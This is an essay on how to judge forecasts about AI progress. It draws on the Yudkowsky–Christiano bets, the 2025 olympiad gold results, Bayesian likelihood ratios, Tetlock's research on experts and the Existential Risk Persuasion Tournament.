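OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad problems, the minimum for gold. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked the proofs for the company.

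Two days later, Google announced the same score on the same five problems, as Willison reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The olympiad's own graders had marked Google's proofs, and the olympiad's president confirmed the result.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants. He pointed out that a team of students would do much better if its leader could give them hints, let them work together, submit only their best attempts, and withdraw quietly if they failed. Google's model had received some general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. Tao's warning is therefore relevant to how impressive the gold was. But it has almost no bearing on who won, because the terms of the prediction mentioned only the time limits and when the system was built.

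Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the rule Christiano had set out in advance. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve it, so his forecast scored well. But the result did not favor his view over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, and a likelihood ratio requires one from each of them.

Mowshowitz judged the outcome "not super clear cut" for this reason. He also quoted Christiano, who said in 2022 that a win for AI might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. Christiano added that he would move less, though in the same direction, if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

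Others thought the gold provided little evidence about AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) blamed bad luck in the choice of problems. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a US team coach, who put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had contained five problems rated 25 or lower. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and an earlier Google system, AlphaProof, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the new models had mainly become more reliable, since they produced five complete proofs with one submission each.

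An easy paper makes gold more likely whichever theory is true, so it should bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Neither man gave figures for an easy paper, but suppose Christiano's theory had given gold a 30% chance and Yudkowsky's had given it 40%. The ratio would be 1.33, and the undecided person would end at 57%. Christiano wrote in 2021 that "gold" depended heavily on the difficulty of the test and that he would rather predict the hardest problem.

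In the discussion under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), one commenter wrote that the headline result was obviously going to happen and should not change the mind of anyone who had been paying attention. Another replied that the timing and the company were still news. The disagreement is partly about the date from which to measure the change in belief. Someone who had followed the field closely had already seen Google's systems score 28 points in 2024 and should have changed their mind then. Yudkowsky and Christiano made their predictions in 2021, so a comparison of their theories has to use the probabilities from that year.

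The gold less clearly supports abrupt progress. The best AI scores were 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and a perfect 42 in 2026, which looks like steady improvement. Two large companies reached the same score within days of each other, much as Christiano would expect in a crowded industry. One mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* observed that AI had solved problems of this size just when a published trend in the length of tasks it can complete predicted. However, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's result came from a small team and a research idea that few people had believed in, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's account.

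The gold result therefore supports the claim that progress comes in jumps less strongly than the claim that AI would master mathematics sooner than Christiano expected. Steep but smooth progress could also have produced it. After the result, one onlooker admitted to having lost track of which models of AI progress had led to the disagreement.

### Which belief should take the blame

Christiano wrote in 2022 that worldviews usually don't get falsified "so much as modestly undermined". Philosophers of science have a general explanation for this. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physical theory yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about the situation and the instruments. When a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument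 to all knowledge in 1951.

When a prediction fails, astronomers have sometimes blamed the broad theory and sometimes another assumption behind the prediction. When Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated with Newton's theory of gravity, some of them questioned the assumption that they knew about every planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, they looked for another unknown planet but never found one. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein replaced it.

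To get from "AI progress will be gradual" to "no gold by 2025", Christiano had to assume that theorem-proving programs were starting from a low level, that even a large increase in spending would not close the gap in four years, and that the contest would contain enough problems that were hard for machines. If any of these assumptions was wrong, AI could win gold even though progress was gradual. Yudkowsky needed assumptions too. If no AI had won, he could have said that the ability was within reach but that no company had bothered to try.

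When a prediction fails, probability theory gives some guidance on how much to doubt the theory and how much to doubt the assumptions added to it. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a theory and 60% sure of an added assumption, and the two are independent. A certain event cannot happen if both are true, and has a 50% chance otherwise. If the event happens, the person's belief in the theory should fall from 80% to 62%, and their belief in the assumption from 60% to 23%. Belief in the assumption falls more because the person was less sure of it to begin with.

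People can often check an assumption separately from the theory, which limits how freely they can use it to excuse a failed prediction. For example, the claim that the 2025 paper was easy rests on Chen's ratings and on comparisons with earlier years, and anyone can look at the problems. Christiano had also named the paper's difficulty as a source of luck more than three years before the result. People should be much less willing to blame a failed prediction on an assumption that nobody mentioned beforehand and nobody can check afterwards.

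### Sharper tests and larger sets

A prediction is a strong test of a theory when the theory makes the outcome much more likely than its rival does, and when both sides already accept the other assumptions behind the prediction. Christiano's test of economic growth nearly meets these conditions. He gave a 70% chance that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky thought the opposite was "massively overdetermined" but gave no number. If he gave Christiano's outcome a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 14, and seeing that outcome would raise an undecided person's belief in Christiano's view from 50% to 93%. Yudkowsky also agreed in advance that even one year of 10% growth, if it clearly came from AI, would sound much more like Christiano's future than his own.

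This test would settle Yudkowsky's side only after AI had transformed or destroyed the world, too late for anyone to use the answer to prepare. Connecting earlier events to the theories usually requires more assumptions.

In a discussion with colleagues, Christiano said he expected the gains from a single clever idea to shrink as more people worked in a field. He said it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory at translation the next year with a tenth of the computing power. He also said he had been surprised by the gains from the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. By his reading of the original paper, it had cut the computing needed for one translation task about a hundredfold. He counted this against his view, but noted that it was one data point among many.

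This test depends on the size of jumps, the subject of the dispute, so it needs fewer added assumptions than the olympiad. It is harder to carry out because companies rarely spend money on repeating an old result more cheaply, and they may not publish how much computing they used. The two never assigned it probabilities.

Several weak predictions can also add up to a strong test. Christiano said in 2022 that updates like the olympiad one were slow going and that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better. If the outcomes are independent under each theory, people can multiply the likelihood ratios, or add the bits. Suppose Yudkowsky had given 60% and Christiano 40% to each of ten events. Each event would shift the odds by a factor of 1.5, towards Yudkowsky if it happened and towards Christiano if it did not. If seven happened, the three that did not would cancel three of them, leaving a factor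 of 1.5⁴, or about 5, in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who started at even odds would move to 84% for Yudkowsky.

A person who checks only one prediction about an unlikely event will probably learn almost nothing, because the event probably won't happen. Christiano considered a set of eight predictions, each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave a 12% chance. If none of the eight came true, the odds would double in Christiano's favour. If exactly one did, they would move in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of about 1.6.

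A varied set of predictions also depends less on any one added assumption. Ten predictions about mathematics contests could all fail because of one mistake about how easily AI can learn mathematics, so they would count for little more than one prediction. That is less likely if the ten cover translation, robots, programming and investment. It is also useful to learn that the two theories give the same numbers for nearly all of the predictions, because then near-term events cannot decide between the theories.

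Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a second prediction in mathematics. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before large economic growth from AI would fit his view better. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Yudkowsky was reluctant to go even to 80%, and said a high figure would mostly reflect his doubts about growth. He put the chance that a machine would prove the hypothesis at all before the world ended at about 40% if the end was only five years away, and 65% if it was further off.

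Claude's proof arrived in November 2026 without any such growth, although Alpöge's guidance makes it debatable whether the proof was automated. If Yudkowsky had settled on 80%, against Christiano's one in three, the likelihood ratio would be 2.4. Multiplying that by the ratio of 2 from the olympiad would take an undecided person to 83% for Yudkowsky's view. That would be too large a shift, partly because Christiano said soon after giving his estimate that such a proof would not surprise him greatly, since he did not know where formal mathematics belonged among the useful things that AI might do. The two results also share an assumption about how well AI can learn mathematics, so the gold medal in 2025 should have led a believer in either theory to raise their probability of a machine proof. The second ratio has to use those later probabilities, which neither man gave.

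## The case for relying on judgement without a settled question

The olympiad result left most of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano open, and other people still had to decide whose opinion to take seriously. People who defend relying on judgement think this is normal. They say people can reason well about large matters without a question that resolves by a set date, and that requiring one excludes much of what people know.

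### Claims that are mostly true

Holden Karnofsky, who took the other side of Caplan's bet on economic growth, holds in *Bayesian Mindset* that a statement means little beyond the "specific, visualizable, falsifiable predictions" that it implies. On this view, someone who says that AI can reason but cannot name any prediction that follows from this has said very little.

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Richard Ngo, a philosopher and AI researcher who used to work on forecasting at OpenAI, criticises the idea that good reasoning consists of assigning probabilities to statements that are each either true or false. He thinks statements can be true to a degree, or true in some senses and false in others. Someone who says that a shop is 500 metres away is roughly right even if the exact distance is 480. In an example Ngo borrows from the writer David Chapman, one person says there is water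 in the fridge, then explains that it is in the cells of the aubergine. Most of the words people use in arguments about AI are far less clear than "water".

Ngo also argues that people mostly reason with models, meaning whole pictures of how something works. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that all points on the surface of a sphere are equally far from its centre. Together, these claims imply that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. Ngo would rather judge the spherical model as a whole. It is closer to the truth than a flat model, and it is good for astronomy but terrible for deciding where to go skiing.

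Someone who follows Ngo can assess "AI can reason" by comparing two models of a language model. One likens it to a student who works out how to solve problems, and the other to a student who has memorised which phrases tend to follow each other. The memorising student is a poor model of a system that solved the invariant subspace problem, while the problem-solving student is a poor model of systems that failed at simple addition when the wording was misleading. They can then say that the problem-solving model is now much closer to the truth in mathematics, and less clearly so elsewhere, without answering "yes" or "no" to the original claim.

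The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied under Ngo's post that the problems were real but that degrees of truth did not help with them. If a shop is not exactly 500 metres away, the useful number is the error in metres. If a word has several meanings, the useful information is which one the speaker meant. Wentworth would treat that meaning as a hidden variable, which a listener cannot observe directly but can learn about from the conversation and the speaker's explanations.

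Suppose a colleague tells you that AI can reason. You might think there is a 50% chance she means that AI can solve unfamiliar problems, a 30% chance she means that it can do so even when the wording is misleading, and a 20% chance she means that the steps a model writes down produce its answer. If you are 95%, 50% and 30% sure of these three claims, you should be about 69% sure that what she said is true (0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%). If she then explains that she meant the written steps, your confidence should fall to 30%, even though you have learned nothing new about AI. The numbers are invented, but two people could likewise disagree about "AI can reason" while agreeing on every fact about AI, because they interpret the sentence differently.

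Ngo answered that there is often no hidden meaning. If a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, you could ask whether "humanity" includes people who have genetically engineered themselves into a new species, or who are frozen and waiting to be revived. The friend has probably never thought about it, and might answer differently depending on how you put the question. Likewise, someone who said in 2015 that machines would never reason had probably not considered a machine that settles famous conjectures but makes arithmetic mistakes.

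Wentworth accepted that some uncertainty about the meaning could remain even if you knew everything about your friend's brain. He compared the meaning to the temperature of a gas, which in the standard model determines how widely the particles' speeds vary. Someone who measured every particle could estimate the temperature very closely but never exactly, and the temperature would still be useful.

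This did not persuade Ngo, who later added that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, does not obey the laws of probability. If Wentworth were at least 80% sure that the Earth is a sphere, he would also have to be at least 80% sure that every point on its surface is equally far from the centre, even though those distances plainly differ.

Wentworth's advice about the shop works quite well for this example. Distances from the Earth's centre to its surface vary by about half a per cent. To within that margin, the Earth is a sphere and all points on its surface are equally far from the centre. The argument goes wrong only when someone drops the margin of error halfway through. Ngo has a better case with the word "reason", because nobody knows what units to measure the error in.

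Wentworth agrees that people should think with large models rather than isolated statements, and he and Ngo both allow evidence to count for or against "AI can reason" before anyone has written a question. But neither explains how to tell whose judgement is good. Ngo admits that nobody has managed to define a degree of truth, so if one person calls a model mostly true and another calls it mostly false, they have no agreed way to find out who is closer. He also thinks nobody should be very confident about a complex subject that nobody can model well, such as superintelligence, so his argument defends vague claims about AI but not confident ones.

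Using a vague word can still commit someone to further claims. Another commenter on the post noted that there is no exact point at which a man becomes bald, but that if you call Jeff bald, you may have to call Sid bald too. Similarly, anyone who said in 2020 that GPT-3 could reason a little should now say that Claude can reason more, or explain what Claude lacks that GPT-3 had.

### Foreseeing a new kind of thing

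A forecasting question takes the possible outcomes as given, and sometimes nobody knows what they are. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* illustrates this with poker. An experienced player does well to estimate the probability of each hand an opponent might hold, but someone who has never heard of card games would do better to ask what the rules are before estimating any probabilities.

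Ngo similarly argues that most of the work in science goes into constructing theories, and that this is why physicists have not found a theory that unites quantum physics with gravity. One bit of evidence rules out half of the possibilities, so if a thousand physicists had each contributed one bit, they could have picked the right theory out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Ngo regards the usual rules of probability as a special case that applies once people have a complete list of candidates, and he thinks they suit bets and prediction markets for that reason.

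A commenter on Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) was much more excited about predicting new types of phenomena than about putting numbers on known ones, and thought that inventing the concept of AGI had been more valuable than basically any estimate of its date. By the same reasoning, people who lived before the industrial revolution would have gained little from guessing when it would come, and more from working out what it would look like and which industries would benefit first.

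The concept of AGI was useful before anyone could define it precisely. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo describes AGI as AI that does about as well as people on a wide range of tasks because it has the same general intelligence. He admits that this is not very precise, since nobody really understands what general intelligence is. But people needed an idea like this before they could ask when AGI would arrive or write the Metaculus questions about it.

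Alexander's post is a good test of the reader's view because it looks back at a forecast that offered both new concepts and a date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. It then estimated how quickly developers' effective computing power would grow, counting both the hardware they could afford and the efficiency of their methods. On these estimates, developers would have enough computing power in the 2050s. According to Alexander, the concepts have lasted very well, since growth in computing did drive progress and people now routinely discuss AI in terms of "time horizons", the length of the tasks it can handle. By early 2026, however, he thought the date was no longer plausible.

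This seems to support the reader, but Alexander could work out what had gone wrong only because Cotra had used numbers. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, using data from Epoch AI, put the real figure at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from the efficiency of training methods, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. A trillionfold increase takes about 12 years at the higher growth rate, compared with about 22 at the lower one. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

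Someone who had predicted only that AI would improve as computing grew would have been right and had no reason to look for a mistake. The prediction would have been little help to a government deciding whether it had 12 years to prepare or 22. The reader's comparison also favours concepts because people remember the ones that turned out well. AGI and time horizons have lasted, but most new ideas about the future of technology have not, and it was hard to tell at the time which would. Ngo himself has written that scientists fully accept a theory only after it makes successful predictions in advance.

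In some cases, a number still does more harm than good. In the discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, an analyst recalled having to estimate in 2015 the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave such different answers that no single figure would have helped anyone make a decision. The analyst persuaded the company to leave the figure out, and drew a flowchart of the ways the market might develop. Such a flowchart shows readers which events to watch for, and they can add probabilities later.

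### What experienced people know before they can say it

Nurses who care for premature babies can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. When researchers asked some of these nurses how they did it, the nurses could not say at first. The researchers then took them through particular cases and drew out a list of signs. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

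In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The surroundings must be regular enough for some signs to predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other people whose intuition works well under pressure. Nurses, firefighters and chess masters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not. They also warned that people can feel just as confident when their intuition is worthless.

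People who work with AI meet the conditions for some judgements and fall far short for others.

| Judgement | Are the surroundings regular? | How soon does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the current model can fix a familiar kind of software bug | Yes, until the next model replaces it | Within minutes |
| Whether a proof contains a good idea | Mostly | Over months, from other mathematicians |
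| Whether next year's models will manage a new task | Partly | After a year |
| When AI will match people at most mental work | Nobody knows | Once, perhaps decades later |
| Whether a model understands what it reads | Nobody knows | Possibly never |

A programmer who has used a model every day for three months has probably seen it succeed and fail thousands of times. If she says that it loses track of large projects, her judgement deserves weight even if she cannot define "losing track". Her opinion about AGI in 2035 deserves much less weight, because her work gives her no feedback on such predictions. Kahneman and Klein noticed that people in other professions can also be experts at some parts of a job and novices at others, without knowing where the boundary lies.

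The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues knew the systems of 2023 well, but they greatly overestimated how long AI would take to solve the most famous problems in mathematics. Familiarity does help with simpler matters, as Barnett found when he looked at the MATH problems after betting on them.

Tacit expertise is therefore a weaker argument against settled questions than it first appears. People trusted the nurses because blood tests kept showing that they were right. The nurses could judge a particular case without a test, but they needed years of tests to develop the skill, and the researchers needed tests to know that the skill was real. Once somebody had listed the signs, other nurses could learn them. A researcher who senses that a model "doesn't really get it" may, like the nurses, have a sound judgement that nobody has put into words yet. The researcher may also be in the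 position of a stock-picker, and cannot tell which from how sure they feel.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of what happens when experts lack good feedback. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at about the same rate, and the experts gave a probability for each. They answered questions both inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock analysed about 28,000 of these forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

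On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome an equal chance. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain or nearly certain did not happen. Specialists were hardly better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Simple formulas that extended recent trends beat nearly everyone, and the experts whom journalists quoted most tended to be less accurate than the others.

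People who know a good deal can still score this badly if they are overconfident. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so someone who gives each of three outcomes a one in three chance always scores 0.67. An expert who gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the others scores 0.06 when the favourite comes true and 1.46 when it does not. The expert does better than 0.67 on average only if the favourite comes true more than 57% of the time. An expert who is right half the time does better than the one in three expected from guessing, but has a worse average score than someone who knows nothing and gives all three outcomes equal chances.

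Tetlock also found that style of thinking mattered more to forecasters' accuracy than qualifications or political views. He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling forecasters hedgehogs if they explained everything with a single grand theory and foxes if they combined several ideas and doubted themselves more. Hedgehogs did worse than foxes, especially on long-range questions in their own fields, but even foxes did not do as well as the best formulas.

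Tetlock's results bear most directly on predictions about how AI will affect society. A distinguished researcher who predicts mass unemployment or a harmless boom from one big idea resembles the hedgehogs. The results also give a reason to compare any expert's predictions with a simple alternative, such as extending the current trend.

Tetlock's findings are weaker evidence about judgements of existing AI systems. His experts could not rerun the Soviet Union with a different leader, whereas an AI researcher can give a model the same problem a thousand times with small changes. That kind of practice comes much closer to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

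Tetlock's study was also limited to questions with settled answers, so it could not measure how well the experts understood why a revolution had happened, or whether a treaty was wise. A defender of judgement can say that the experts' real skill lay in questions like these, and that, as with Yudkowsky's rocket, a person may understand the destination without being able to predict the path. But someone who claims this should still give some evidence of the skill. Tetlock's experts also believed they understood the countries they studied, and most of them were no better than outsiders at predicting what would happen there.

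Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a middle position when it launched a forecasting project for technology policy. CSET's *Future Indices* calls expert predictions indispensable, but says they are hard to build on and that it is hard to see where others might disagree with them or what evidence supports or contradicts them. CSET therefore kept the experts' broad scenarios and looked for measurable questions that would show which scenario was becoming more likely.

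### Bold calls that nobody scored

Few people have a forecasting record like the ones Tetlock compiled. More often, they have a reputation for having seen something coming, and people disagree about how much that should count. In 2022, there was a long quarrel about how much Yudkowsky's reputation should count. In December 2021, he had said that AGI would probably arrive well before 2050. When the Metaculus estimate then moved from 2052 to 2035, he pointed out that it had moved towards his view.

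A forecasting enthusiast called Jotto objected that Yudkowsky tells people he anticipates events well but avoids forecasts that anyone could score. Jotto thought that a real track record requires many clear questions with stated probabilities. Otherwise, pundits can make loose statements and take credit for whichever ones fit what happens. Christiano, also irritated, added that saying a forecasting method does not work means little unless you name a better one and compare the two.

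Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that there is nothing strange about thinking one Metaculus estimate is wrong. A physicist might disagree with Metaculus about a single technology without being good at forecasting in general. Bensinger called predictions "the gold standard," but he thought that even a hundred scored predictions about AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. He thought the rest comes from how well people's explanations fit what everyone already knows. He believed that nobody could predict benchmark results extremely well for years, and he would change his mind if somebody did.

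The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Bensinger agreed that written predictions deserve extra weight, because they protect against hindsight and lying, and that Yudkowsky should not get much public credit for a prediction without numbers. Jotto accepted that bets and other informal evidence are better than nothing, but complained that Bensinger kept exaggerating the opposing view. If unscored statements are weak evidence, that limits blame as well as praise, and Bensinger did catch some of the critics being inconsistent about this. They said that Yudkowsky had no track record because nobody could score his statements, and then cited unscored statements to show that his track record was bad.

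Christiano's recollections of his forecasts show why such recollections are hard to use as evidence. He wrote that as early as 2013 he had expected AI to beat the best Go players within a few years, and that inside OpenAI he had given at least a 25% chance that language models would work as well as GPT-3 did simply by growing larger. He was fairly confident that Yudkowsky had given lower probabilities for both. But he said other people should not find this particularly convincing, since he had not published these as explicit predictions.

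Counting only the successes can also make a poor record look excellent. Suppose someone makes 30 bold predictions over ten years, each with a 20% chance of being right. About six will come true. An admirer can make the forecaster look brilliant by listing only those six, and an opponent can make them look foolish by listing only the other 24. Both lists are accurate, but you can't work out the 20% from either one alone.

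As evidence, a written scenario falls somewhere between a scored record and a reputation. *On AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario that forecasts AGI in 2027. Its author would normally have laughed at such a forecast and ignored it, but read this one because Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had made a similar set of predictions in 2021 that now looked prescient. Readers could see this without a score because the predictions were public, dated and detailed enough to compare with events. *On AI 2027* also notes that many were slightly wrong about timing or details, and that such errors matter much more for a forecast only two years ahead. People can reasonably give weight to a bold prediction like Kokotajlo's if he made it publicly beforehand, most others disagreed at the time, and they also look at his other predictions.

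### Checks that need no settled question

People can examine the reasons for a claim even when nobody can settle it. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that a forecaster's reasons and models are often more valuable than the final number. The post promotes a forecasting system built around stated reasons, so its author has an interest in making this argument, but Cotra's report supports the point. She wrote that of the four main parts of her model, she had spent the least time on the efficiency of training methods. She based her estimate for that part mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems. Alexander recounts that the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out this weakness long before anyone could know that it would throw the date off, so a reader in 2022 could have discounted the date without waiting for AGI.

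Stated reasons also help people who suspect bias. One of Alexander's readers wondered whether social pressure had pushed Cotra to choose a respectable date and adjust the numbers to match. Alexander looked into it and thought this less likely than before, because there had been almost no other research on training efficiency for her to choose from. The reader was not fully convinced, and pointed out that Cotra had later changed several other parts of the model, and that each change made the date earlier. If Cotra had only said that AGI was decades away, they would have had no particular numbers to argue about and could only have argued about her character.

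Reasons matter even more when someone reaches a conclusion long before everyone else. Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence, and says that scientists therefore reach the truth much later than some farsighted people. One of its examples is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. He published his calculation, so other scientists could check his assumptions in the decades before the warming became obvious. They would have had no good reason to listen to someone who only had a strong feeling that the Earth would warm, even though that person would also have been right.

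People can also say what their view rules out, even if they cannot give a date or a probability. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) doubted that language models were close to AGI, and a commenter asked for a specific thing that such models would not be able to do soon. That is a fair question to ask any sceptic, and it does not require a bet. Someone who believes that models only recombine what they have read should be very surprised if a model solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, as Claude did with the invariant subspace problem. If a change of wording makes models fail at arithmetic, that should surprise anyone who believes they reason soundly.

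This works only if people write down beforehand which results their view rules out. Otherwise the sceptic can decide that the solution was a recombination after all, and the optimist can decide that odd wording confuses people too. Either might be right, but a view that fits every result doesn't help predict the next one.

Finally, several people can judge the same evidence separately. If ten mathematicians read an AI's proof without conferring and nine say that it contains a new idea, that is stronger evidence than one mathematician's impression, even though "new idea" still has no definition. But some agreement arises by chance. Two judges who each said "yes" 80% of the time without reading the proofs would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement between judges who say "yes" that often is informative only if it is well above 68%.

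The judges must also be independent, and people who study AI often are not, since they read the same posts and go to the same parties. The reader who suspected social pressure noted that Cotra and another researcher, Joe Carlsmith, had both revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them. Cotra had said that her changes came more from thinking and talking to people than from events. If ten researchers reach the same view by talking to each other, their agreement may be little better evidence than one researcher's opinion.

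Agreement is harder to dismiss when it comes from opponents. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition when they began working together, but they subtitled their article *A Failure to Disagree*. Marcus and Bubeck could try something similar by reading the same unlabelled solutions, some by people and some by machines, and marking the ones they think involve reasoning. They would not need to agree on a definition of reasoning first, and they could start looking for one by discussing any solutions they marked differently.

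## Whether accuracy on short-term questions shows good judgement on large ones

A forecaster's record would be most useful if it showed whom to trust on questions that nobody can settle for decades. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may also be good at judging when AI will match people or how dangerous it will be, but the two tasks may require different skills. Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts that help test whether accuracy on the first kind of question carries over to the second.

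### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They refined their forecasts in teams and competed for prizes for good written explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold particular views about the distant future.

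Of the 172 questions, 38 had outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Four of the outcomes were AI test results: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a benchmark of questions about long texts), and gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
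|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the superforecasters expected the first olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. Christiano, who lost to Yudkowsky on the same question, had a year earlier put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

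In climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they understood it better. Or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

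Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had been less accurate than similar formulas two decades earlier. In the tournament, the formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the formula that extended the trend.

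The experts' lead on AI may also depend on very few people. Hadshar reports that only five AI specialists answered a question about when AGI would exist, and nine answered one about the date of "advanced AI".

### Accuracy and views about long-term risk

The tournament's AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk, so it gave little reason to take one group's view more seriously than the other's.

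A correlation near zero can mean that two things are unrelated or that one of them is hard to measure. A person's score on 38 questions reflects both skill and luck, and the luck weakens any correlation between scores and estimates of AI risk. Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and those estimates is 0.3, and that only a fifth of the variation in scores comes from skill. The expected correlation between scores and estimates is then about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2). Among 169 people, chance alone can produce correlations as large as 0.15, positive or negative, so the organisers would probably have missed the link.

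Luck also matters more when the questions are related, as those about MATH and MMLU are. If the correlation between errors on different questions averages only 0.1, then 38 questions provide about as much information as eight unrelated ones (38 ÷ (1 + 37 × 0.1)).

The four AI results show how much it can matter whether results are independent. If they were independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. With that likelihood ratio of 65, someone who began evenly split on which group understood AI progress better would become 98% confident that it was the experts. But all four results happened largely because language models improved faster than either group expected. If they were bound to happen together or not at all, they would count as only one result. The olympiad figures alone give a ratio of 3.7, which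 would raise the same person's confidence in the experts to only 79%.

The overall score also combines subjects in which the same expectation had opposite effects. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have gained points on AI and lost them on hydrogen. Averaging the two would hide any special skill at forecasting AI, which is the skill most relevant to AI risk.

The long-term estimates are unreliable too. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100. At least some of them must have contradicted themselves, because anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. Hadshar found other signs that answers depended on the wording. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, but about 38% agreed with the statement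 that it would arise within 50 years.

For these reasons, the missing correlation does not show that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-term risk. It does count against a very strong link. If skill had almost completely determined people's views on risk, even such a noisy score should have had a correlation of about 0.45 with those views. The tournament also fails to support two popular arguments: that the 0.38% can be trusted because superforecasters have good records, and that the 3% can be trusted because the experts did better on benchmarks.

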